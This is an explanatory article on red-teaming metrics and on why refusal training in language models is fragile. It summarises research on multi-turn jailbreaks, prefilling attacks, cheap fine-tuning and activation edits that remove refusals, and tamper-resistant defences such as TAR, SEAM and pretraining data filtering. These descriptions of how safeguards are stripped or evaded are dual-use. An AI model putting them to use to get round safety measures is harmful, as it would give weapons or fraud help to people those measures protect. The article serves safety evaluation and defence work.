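In a hypothetical first round, 60 of 1,000 attacks succeed, an ASR of 6%. The developer trains the model on those 60 failures and sends the same 1,000 attacks again. Only 10 succeed, so the developer reports that the ASR has fallen to 1%. But when the same red team writes 1,000 new attacks, 40 succeed. The true improvement was from 6% to about 4%, and the rest of the reported drop came from retesting the model on attacks it had been trained to refuse.

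A developer's measured ASR can be too low even if it never trains on the test requests. Suppose it makes ten versions of a model, all with a true ASR of 3%, and tests each with 500 independently chosen attacks. On average, a version will fail 15 times. The luckiest of the ten will typically fail only 9 or 10 times, an ASR of about 2%, and the developer will choose that version. If all ten versions are tested with the same attacks, their results will be more alike and luck will matter less, but the chosen version's measured ASR will still tend to be too low. Microsoft and Reflection AI both used their benchmarks during development, which is a sensible way to choose between versions but makes the scores less reliable as a final evaluation.

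A fix may also cover only the wording that failed. If the model wrote a scam letter for someone who claimed to be a novelist, a few dozen training examples may teach it to refuse anyone who makes that claim. It may then still write the letter for a screenwriter, and refuse to help a real novelist with a harmless scene about a bank. Adding varied examples reduces both problems. Including harmless requests that make the same claim also helps, because the model then has to learn what separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

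Reflection AI hired the security company Gray Swan to look for attacks that still worked on Beam. Gray Swan's automated attacker sent up to 200 messages for each harmful goal. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but it found at least one working attack for most goals involving cyberattacks, influence campaigns and general harmful content, and for fewer than half of the biological and chemical goals. A low ASR per attempt can therefore mean that training has made successful wordings rare without eliminating them.

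Refusals can also fail in another language or later in a conversation. For Phi-3.5, longer conversations were a much bigger weakness than a change of language. Its refusals mostly carried over from English to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, although it often refused in English whatever language the user had written in. But in all four languages, Microsoft's red-teamers could get violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech by drawing the model into role-play over several turns.

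Averages can hide failures in later turns. If a model fails on 2% of first turns, 8% of second turns and 23% of third turns, the average is 11%. Beam's failure rate on harmful requests, also about 11%, is likewise an average over all turns. If it were the same at every turn and each failure were independent, a conversation with three harmful requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one failure:

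$$1-0.889^3\approx 0.30$$

Developers have started to pay more attention to the limits of single-prompt refusal tests. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that refusal rates on single prompts may not show how a model behaves in practice, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

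### Tests the developer hasn't trained on

Developers usually check for overfitting with held-out attacks, which they haven't used for training or for choosing between versions. They can compare the attack success rate on these with the rate on attacks of similar difficulty from earlier rounds. If the rate is 4% on the held-out attacks and 1% on the earlier ones, much of the apparent progress is specific to the earlier attacks.

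Beam scored 83.3% for biological weapons on Reflection AI's own benchmark, but it declined only 64.6% of 398 high-risk biology requests on BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The lower BioTIER score may reflect a harder test rather than overfitting to Reflection AI's benchmark.

Most of Beam's 19-point drop probably comes from harder requests or a stricter policy, because other developers' models dropped too. The larger gpt-oss model dropped by about 17 points, to 61.3%, Muse Glimmer by 10 points, and GLM-5.3 by at least 30. Their developers couldn't have tuned them to a benchmark that wasn't yet public. Beam also answered 97.2% of BioTIER's harmless questions, so it wasn't refusing biology indiscriminately.

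A test can be new and still resemble the training data. Handshake and Mercor supplied conversations for Reflection AI's benchmark and also did the outside red-teaming, and the failures found there went into training. Gray Swan provided jailbreaks for training and later tested the model, including during development. People who write attacks professionally have habits, and a model can learn those habits even if no prompt appears in both training and testing. A final test by people who contributed nothing to the training data would be stronger evidence.

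Benchmarks also lose value when they become public. Reflection AI plans to release its own, which will let others check its results but may also put the test requests into future models' training data. For this reason, Gray Swan publishes the safety results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the test items private. The tracker measures how well the safeguards of 54 models withstand jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons. According to iAfrica, these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, and open-weight models are generally easier to manipulate than hosted ones.

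A developer can keep its test results reliable by setting aside a few hundred requests per category at the start and giving them to someone outside the training team. The set needs conversations that turn harmful late, requests in several languages, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because ordinary scores are most likely to be misleading in these cases. The tester reports only whether the model passed each category and keeps the failed prompts secret. If the model fails, the developer's own red team has to find the weakness again before the developer can fix it, which is slower than training on the failures. Even a pass or fail result reveals a little about the set, so the tester should switch to a new one after several attempts.

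## Why further training removes refusals so easily

The tests described so far measure a model as its developer published it. Someone who has the weights can train the model further, and researchers have repeatedly removed most of a model's refusals this way for $200 or less. Where they checked, the model did about as well on general tests as before.

Further training removes refusals easily because refusal training changes whether a model helps but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so nobody has to teach it anything new.

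It is less settled why so little training is enough to remove refusals. Different researchers have suggested that refusals depend largely on the first few words of the answer, that they depend on a simple signal inside the network, that safety training adds only a thin layer of changes on top of older abilities, or that pretraining is so much larger than safety training.

### Ten examples, twenty cents

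In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The models were Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. The researchers then sent each model 330 new harmful requests from 11 categories, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst grade.

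| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for safety training. Fine-tuning the model on ten examples afterwards cost less than $0.20. Ten examples can't have taught it much about 11 kinds of harm, so it must already have been able to write most of the harmful answers it gave after fine-tuning.

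Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, got a similar result with a model ten times the size of the small Llama. (LoRA is a common low-cost form of fine-tuning.) They spent less than $200, including the cost of the training data, and used one graphics processor. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the fine-tuned model refused 5 (0.6%). The fine-tuned model also refused only about 12 of 103 requests for copyrighted material, although the training data contained none.

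Lermen and colleagues counted refusals rather than useful answers. However, their modified model scored slightly higher than the original on two general benchmarks (63% vs. 62% and 83% vs. 82%), so the training hadn't noticeably damaged its abilities.

*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025), a study done with the research organisation FAR.AI, also measured how useful the harmful answers were. It tested a 70-billion-parameter open-weight version of DeepSeek's R1 and three hosted models that customers could fine-tune: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and the highest harmfulness score on StrongREJECT was 6%. After training on a few thousand examples each, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused.

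One version of the DeepSeek model scored even higher, at 93%, but its answers had become much worse and no longer contained any reasoning, which the automated judge had missed. Murphy and colleagues therefore read answers from the version they reported and found them typically detailed. They also looked for subjects on which the DeepSeek model consistently refused and found none. Across more than 30 variations of the attack, the model still answered its most frequently refused request seven times.

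These models are now old, but the private versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained for misuse also lost nearly all their refusals. Murphy and colleagues conclude that anyone deciding whether to release a model that others can fine-tune should treat it as being as dangerous as the most dangerous version fine-tuning could produce.

### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the same two models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers in their 2023 study. A business might use this kind of data to make a model more helpful. After training on one collection, the share of harmful requests whose answers got the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. A second collection had a slightly smaller effect. A third, which taught Llama 2 to discuss images, raised that model's share from 0% to 18.8%.

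Further training consistently weakened refusals more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other harm categories. A business that rechecks its model with only a few requests about weapons could miss most of the damage.

The effect of further training also varied between models and tasks. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and Google's Gemma 1.1 7B on three harmless tasks and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on the same 330 requests.

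| Task | Llama 2 (1.5% before) | Gemma (1.8% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| Solving maths problems | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Gemma barely changed. A well-meaning user therefore can't predict the damage from the task alone and has to test the model again.

Adding safety examples to the training data helps. When Qi and colleagues added 500 of them to the dataset that had raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 31.8%, the rate was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. That is still about four times the original rate, so mixing in refusals doesn't fully replace the developer's safety training. Someone who wants to remove the refusals will also leave these examples out.

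### The first few tokens

Refusals tend to begin with similar words. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Each token a model writes depends on the ones before it, so these opening words strongly influence the rest of the answer.

In a 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues took the base version of Llama 2, which had no refusal training, and made its answers start with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by declining usually goes on declining. A developer can therefore make a model look much safer by changing little more than the first few words of its answers.

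Refusal training seems to mainly change the first few tokens of a model's answer. Qi and colleagues gave the base and refusal-trained versions of Llama and Gemma the same harmful answers and compared the probabilities they assigned to each token. The versions differed most over the first few tokens. Their probabilities were much closer further in, so a refusal-trained model that had begun a harmful answer often continued it. When Llama's answer already contained the first five tokens of a harmful reply, the attack success rate was 42.1%.

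The usual training methods do little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that starts explaining how to build a bomb and then breaks off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the grader to penalize.

A toy case shows why such refusals are easy to reverse. Suppose that a model can open its answer to a harmful request in only two ways, by refusing or by complying, and that the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of refusing. Suppose also that once it has started to comply, it completes a harmful answer 90% of the time. The chance of a harmful answer is then

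$$0.01\times 0.9=0.9\%$$

Language models work with scores that behave like log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of refusing, the log-odds of refusing are ln 99, or about 4.6. Changing the odds to 99 to 1 in favour of complying moves the log-odds to about −4.6, a shift of about 9.2.

| | Odds of refusing | Log-odds | Chance of complying | Chance of a harmful answer |
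|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 1% | 0.9% |
| Halfway | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% | 45% |
| After | 1 to 99 | −4.6 | 99% | 89.1% |

The 90% is the same in every row because only the model's choice of opening changes, while its ability to continue the answer stays the same. Teaching a model a new subject is much harder because training has to change its probabilities at many points in the answer and get the facts right at each one.

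Fine-tuning also has its strongest effect at this point. If a model gives a probability $p$ to the next token in a training example, the standard method raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. In the toy case, the compliant opening has a probability of 1%, so $1-p$ is 0.99, compared with only 0.1 for a later token that the model already expects with 90% probability. Most of the early training therefore goes into reversing the refusal.

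Qi and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples. The adjustments were largest for the first few tokens, and the attack success rate rose very quickly.

| Training steps | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

(A step is one round of adjustments to the weights.)

They then repeated the training with a penalty for changing the model's probabilities, which was strongest over the first five tokens. The same kind of harmful examples raised the ASR to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is good evidence that changes to the opening tokens cause much of the damage. The penalty is a suitable protection for a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but someone training a downloaded model can leave it out.

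Changing the training method can make refusals less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that models given their training examples in stages suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as models trained with standard preference optimisation.

### A signal inside the network

The opening words a reader sees come from the model's activations, its internal numbers. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a particular pattern in these activations, which they call a direction. The more strongly the pattern is present, the more the concept influences what the model does next.

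In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each model's activations largely controlled refusal. When they removed it, the model answered most harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B normally lists the health benefits of yoga, but with the direction added, it declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

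The researchers could switch refusals both off and on using the pattern, so it must help cause them. Removing it required no further training and no examples of harmful answers, and they report that doing so had little effect on the models' other abilities.

The method worked better on some models than others. Attacks on the modified Llama 2 70B succeeded 4.4% of the time when the model ran with Meta's default safety instructions and 62.9% of the time without them. For Alibaba's Qwen 72B, the rate was just under 80% either way. Written instructions can therefore restore some of the lost refusals, but whoever runs the model can leave them out.

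If refusals depend on one simple signal, further training could remove them by weakening that signal or changing how later layers respond to it, while leaving nearly everything else in the model unchanged. Arditi and colleagues' results make this explanation plausible. But they changed the models directly rather than fine-tuning them, so their results don't show that ordinary fine-tuning works this way.

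Later research suggests that a single direction doesn't fully explain refusal. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons or because the model lacks an ability, and found a different direction for each. Yet strengthening any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. So models may have several internal signals for refusal that have mostly the same effect.

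Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. In a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, described in *Minionese*, jailbroken models could still register a request as harmful while answering it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. A model that has lost its refusals may therefore have lost only the connection between recognising a harmful request and declining it.

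### A wrapper around old abilities

Nobody can list everything a large language model can do, so it is hard to check which abilities fine-tuning has left intact. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by building small models whose abilities they knew.

In one experiment, researchers took a model that could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. Suppose the first letter is *a*, the second is *b*, and every training string has exactly three more *b*s than *a*s. The model can answer every training example correctly by counting the *a*s as before and adding three. It would then seem to have learned to count *b*s, but it would still be using its old ability with a small correction.

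Jain and colleagues call such a correction a wrapper. They found that fine-tuning usually added a wrapper and rarely altered the ability underneath. The wrappers were often confined to a small part of the network. Disabling a few weights or neurons could restore the original behaviour, and so could a little more training on a task that used the old ability.

Refusal training may leave the model able to compose a harmful answer and only add a wrapper that makes it decline instead. Further training on a task that needs the covered-up ability would then remove the wrapper, even if the person doing the training had no harmful intent. Jain and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for the accidental loss of refusals.

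Their evidence comes from models far simpler than any chatbot. Most of the tasks were counting or finding symbols, and the most realistic test used models trained on very simple children's stories. However, studies of real language models support the same conclusion. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), a study of editing refusals out of models, cites research in which preference optimisation taught a model to bypass its ability to produce toxic text but did not remove that ability.

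### The pull of pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining because pretraining used so much more data than alignment training. The paper calls this tendency elasticity.

Their argument uses the link between prediction and compression. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it into fewer bits, so the amount of compression shows how well the model fits that text. Suppose that a model has learned from a very large dataset (pretraining) and a small one (refusal training), and that someone now adds a little data of a third kind. According to their theorem, the fit to both of the original datasets gets worse, and up to a constant factor

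$$\frac{\text{loss of fit to refusal data}}{\text{loss of fit to pretraining data}}\approx\frac{\text{size of pretraining data}}{\text{size of refusal data}}$$

If pretraining used ten trillion tokens and refusal training used one billion, further training would make the refusals deteriorate about 10,000 times as fast as what the model learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The smaller dataset is the weaker spring, so it stretches much further when someone pulls on them.

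The proof assumes the model learns from all the data at once, whereas developers train on pretraining data first and refusals afterwards. It also assumes the data follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues consider the proof's main theoretical weakness. So the figure of 10,000 is not a forecast for a real model.

Ji and colleagues trained small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the largest number of safe answers started out the safest, but they deteriorated fastest and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were close to their pretrained behaviour. The same pattern appeared when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, so it isn't limited to safety training.

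The early decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If this trend continues, refusals could become easier to remove as models grow. But the largest model in the size comparison had only seven billion parameters, and other evidence is mixed. Murphy and colleagues report that larger models can be more vulnerable to some fine-tuning attacks, while Young cites a comparison of 24 open-weight models in which size didn't determine how easily an edit removed refusals.

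A return to pretraining can't be the whole explanation either. In the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, the base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, while the chat version did so for 87.9% after six steps of harmful training. The chat version had probably lost only its refusals and kept the instruction-following skill it gained in post-training.

### Where the explanations agree and compete

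All four explanations imply that a model's harmful abilities survive refusal training, and that what blocks them is small compared with the rest of the model. The explanations are also fairly compatible, because they describe different parts of the same process. An internal signal could make "I cannot" the most likely opening. The wrapper that Jain and colleagues describe could be the set of changes that connects this signal to harmful requests. Training may produce only a thin wrapper because there is so little refusal data compared with pretraining data.

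The explanations for why refusals are so easily lost suggest different ways to make them last. If refusal training affects only the first few tokens of an answer, training models to refuse later in the answer should help a lot. Qi and colleagues tried this in 2024 by training a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. The training cut the ASR from 42.1% to 2.8% for attacks that supply the first five tokens of a harmful reply. The model also lost fewer of its refusals in harmless fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still made it comply with harmful requests, though often at a lower ASR than before.

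This result suggests that the shallowness of refusals explains jailbreaks and accidental loss of refusals better than it explains deliberate removal. Even a refusal that extends through the whole answer is learned behavior, and someone with harmful examples can train the model to respond differently at every token.

Jain and colleagues' findings are more discouraging for refusal training. If the dangerous ability is intact under the wrapper, a thicker wrapper only makes it harder to reach, and a developer who wants lasting protection has to keep the ability out of the model or remove it. Elasticity is more discouraging still, because extra safety training made the later decline steeper in Ji and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used ordinary training on safe answers, so they don't rule out better methods. Arditi and colleagues' work suggests that developers might spread refusals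 over more of the network, so that no single change can switch them off.

Attempts to remove refusals don't always eliminate all of them. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) cut the refusal rate of a 320-billion-parameter model by 41 to 89 percentage points, but some refusals about violence, sexual content and hate survived every edit they tried. Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that refusals weren't uniformly harder to remove from the newer models. Depending on the pair and the method, the newer model's remaining refusal rate ranged from 26 percentage points below the older model's to 37 points above it.

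Both studies edited the weights directly, so their results may not carry over to further training. The surviving refusals also offer limited reassurance to a developer worried about catastrophic misuse, because violence, sexual content and hate are mostly not the subjects where a model's knowledge adds most to an attacker's existing abilities.

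## Safeguards designed to survive modification

Ordinary refusals rarely survive fine-tuning, so researchers have looked for safeguards that do. A tamper-resistant safeguard is built into the weights and designed to keep working after other people modify the model.

A safeguard designed to survive modification must leave the model useful before an attack and still prevent it from giving harmful help afterward. Overwriting the weights with random numbers would prevent harmful help but make the model useless. An attacker also needs a model that works, so *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for these safeguards, counts tampering as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general ability.

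The practical aim is to make removing a safeguard cost more than most attackers can pay. No safeguard has to withstand unlimited effort, because someone who can afford to pretrain a model can make one without safeguards.

Some methods try to make safeguards survive modification by training the model further after it has learned dangerous knowledge. TAR trains the model to resist harmful fine-tuning, SEAM trains it so that harmful fine-tuning ruins it, and other methods disrupt its internal processing of dangerous subjects. Data filtering, which has the strongest evidence so far, removes dangerous material from the training data to keep the model from learning it.

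### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or a method that suppresses dangerous knowledge. A training program then repeats this cycle hundreds of times:

1. It copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful material, as an attacker would.
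2. It measures how harmful the copy has become.
3. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would do less damage, while preserving the model's general ability.

In symbols, the program looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_{1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{general}}(\theta)$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and $L_{\text{harm}}$ penalizes how harmful the model is with those weights. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over simulated attacks. $L_{\text{general}}$ penalizes the model for getting worse at ordinary text or for processing it differently inside the network. The two $\lambda$s set how much each penalty counts. Ordinary refusal training has no term for what happens after an attack, so it does nothing to favour refusals that survive one.

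The choice of harm penalty mattered a great deal. An earlier approach rewarded the model for making the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the errors rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell quickly, so the penalty did little to hinder the attacker. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, meaning that the attacked model spreads probability widely over possible next tokens. This eventually impeded the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

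TAR was tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with WMDP, a set of four-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons, on which random guessing scores 25%. The scores after attack are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. The general scores come from a broad exam that leaves out subjects related to WMDP.

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | General score, no defence | General score, TAR |
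|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

By these averages, TAR worked very well. It also lowered the model's general ability by 10.6 percentage points, a large drop for a developer who competes on benchmark scores.

TAR did much less for refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against a TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. The TAR model was also considerably worse at conversation, scoring 6.3 on a test where the ordinary model scored 8.1.

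### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method that leaves a model usable for ordinary work but is intended to make it lose the general ability an attacker wants as it learns harmful behavior.

The method relies on gradients. For any set of examples, the gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's errors fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_h$ be the gradient for harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient for harmless ones. If an attacker takes one small training step of size $\eta$ on harmful examples, the model's error on harmless examples changes by about

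$$-\eta\,\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert\cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients and the double bars mean length. If the gradients point the same way, the cosine is 1 and harmful training improves general ability too. If they are at right angles, it has no effect. If they point in opposite directions, the cosine is −1 and each step toward harmful answers is a step away from competence. With gradients of length 2, a step size of 0.01 and a cosine of −0.5, the error on harmless examples rises by 0.02. The damage can accumulate over many steps, although the gradients change as the weights do.

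SEAM therefore trains the model to minimize this cosine. It also adds a penalty that makes harmful answers less likely, which forces the attacker to take more steps and do more damage to the model. A third part of the training teaches refusals and keeps the model stable. When Wang and colleagues left that part out, the model's general performance fell almost to the level of random guessing.

The attack on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model used harmful examples from categories that SEAM's training hadn't covered. An automated classifier assigned the harm scores. The general score, an average over four benchmarks, was 50.9% before the attack.

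| Strength of attack | Harm score, undefended | Harm score, SEAM | General score, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 27.1% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| Second | 78.5% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| Third | 79.2% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Fourth | 79.6% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Strongest | 77.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The strong attacks left a model that was useless for harm and for most other purposes. Wang and colleagues consider a model compromised if its harm score is above 10% and its general score is above 30%, and the weakest attack narrowly succeeded by that definition.

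SEAM had little effect on general ability before an attack (50.8% against 51.6% for the undefended model), and users could still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks about as well as before. When only a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the harm score rose to 76.6% without SEAM but only 9.5% with it, and the SEAM model kept its general ability. This could help a business that fine-tunes a model on data it hasn't checked carefully.

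Self-destruction is a limited deterrent because an attacker who ruins one copy still has the original download and can try again with a gentler attack. Wang and colleagues left for later research attacks designed to pursue a harmful task while preserving general ability. They also tested SEAM only on models with at most eight billion parameters.

### Scrambling the model's internal processing

Other defences work on a model's activations. Circuit breaking trains the model to keep its usual activations on harmless text but produce quite different ones on harmful text, so it can no longer process the subject properly. RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful requests toward random noise. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations during training to bring out bad behaviour, and trains it to behave well despite the disturbance.

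These methods can work well on the model as released, but their effects tend to fade quickly once it is modified. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, one method, RMU, cut the biology score from 70.5% to 31.2%, but fine-tuning raised it back to 64.9% on average. In the same study, circuit breaking made refusals less durable than ordinary training did, with an average attack success rate of 84.8% after tampering.

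### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

If refusal training only hides dangerous information a model has learned, keeping that information out of the training data is a more durable safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this approach by pretraining models from scratch with and without text on dangerous biology. The team came mostly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and UK AISI.

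A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that might be relevant to weapons. A program then flagged every document in the training data that contained at least two of those terms. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more specialised text. The milder version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier that judged what they were about, and it removed 4.96% of documents.

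The classifier cleared nearly half of what the word list had flagged, so the stricter filter probably removed a lot of harmless scientific text. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models repeated some text in training to reach that total, because filtering had removed documents. O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with an unfiltered model and with versions of it protected by circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training. They left out TAR because earlier studies had found it compute-intensive, fragile and damaging to general ability.

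A model can score 46% on the original WMDP biology questions by always picking the longest answer, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the test can overstate what a model knows. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. For a second test with 1,076 questions, they scored each possible answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the choices.

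On the first test, the filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than the models with circuit breaking. On the second, they did no better than chance. Without tampering, filtering was therefore about as good as the best defences added after pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning each one for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, and the researchers estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out of the models.

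Filtering did not visibly reduce general ability. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on 53 exam subjects outside biology and on tests of common sense and reading. But none of these models was very capable. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original biology questions. They also concede that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

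### How much protection 10,000 steps gives

The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining and took roughly 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, and the extra computing costs little.

An attacker would probably find good training data hard to get. The questions and accompanying documents for the WMDP benchmark cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they contain only a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge. An attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and an expert's help to assemble comparable data. That would stop many amateurs, but probably not a state or a well-funded group. Nobody yet knows how the effort spent on such data relates to what a model learns from it.

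The filter also limits only the facts a model learns in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but easy with the summary of a particular biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the summary was in the prompt, because they could understand it without having learned the facts beforehand. A user could therefore get around the filter by pasting in dangerous papers or connecting the model to a search engine.

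A filtered model can still use information from papers that a user supplies. This weakness matters less when the user could understand the papers alone, and more when the model can explain them to someone who couldn't. Adding circuit breaking largely stopped the filtered model from using the supplied text, so the two defences complement each other. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

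The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn later. This helped little, and in some cases the models' scores on the real questions went up. The researchers suspect that even wrong text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Most leading open-weight models are far larger than 6.9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to them. However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models.

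*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the pretraining text and also trained the model at intervals to get worse at predicting the unwanted material, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as one trained with filtering alone. The trade-off between this protection and the model's other knowledge improved as models got larger. The result is promising, but the study measured how well the model predicts medical text, which is quite different from being able to help someone make a weapon.

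### Which harms filtering suits

Data filtering works best when harm requires precise knowledge that appears in relatively few documents, as with biological and chemical weapons. Today's small test models, at least, can't work out the details of a difficult laboratory procedure from general chemistry and a command of language.

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering training data. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. When the October 2026 study of protein models began, nobody had tested how well such filtering withstands further training in biological models.

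Filtering training data works poorly against hate speech, harassment and fraud. Writing a convincing scam letter, for example, takes fluent prose, some knowledge of how banks write to customers and a willingness to deceive. A developer can't filter out the first two without ruining the model. The willingness to deceive isn't confined to a few documents that a developer could remove, and a model can pick it up from a handful of examples.

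O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data. In both, the filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs some experience of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these projects and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering can durably remove knowledge but not propensities, such as being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request. This hypothesis fits the results so far but has not been confirmed.

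In the eight-category grid used earlier, filtering would therefore help most with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would probably help only partly with cyberattacks, since attackers and defenders use much of the same programming knowledge. For self-harm, a developer might filter out detailed descriptions of methods, but the model could still encourage someone in distress to hurt themselves. Developers would have to rely almost entirely on refusal training for fraud, harassment and election disinformation.

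### What happened when other researchers tried to break them

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., ICLR 2025) re-examined TAR and RepNoise. It tested the models the original teams had published, using only the kinds of attack those teams claimed their safeguards could withstand.

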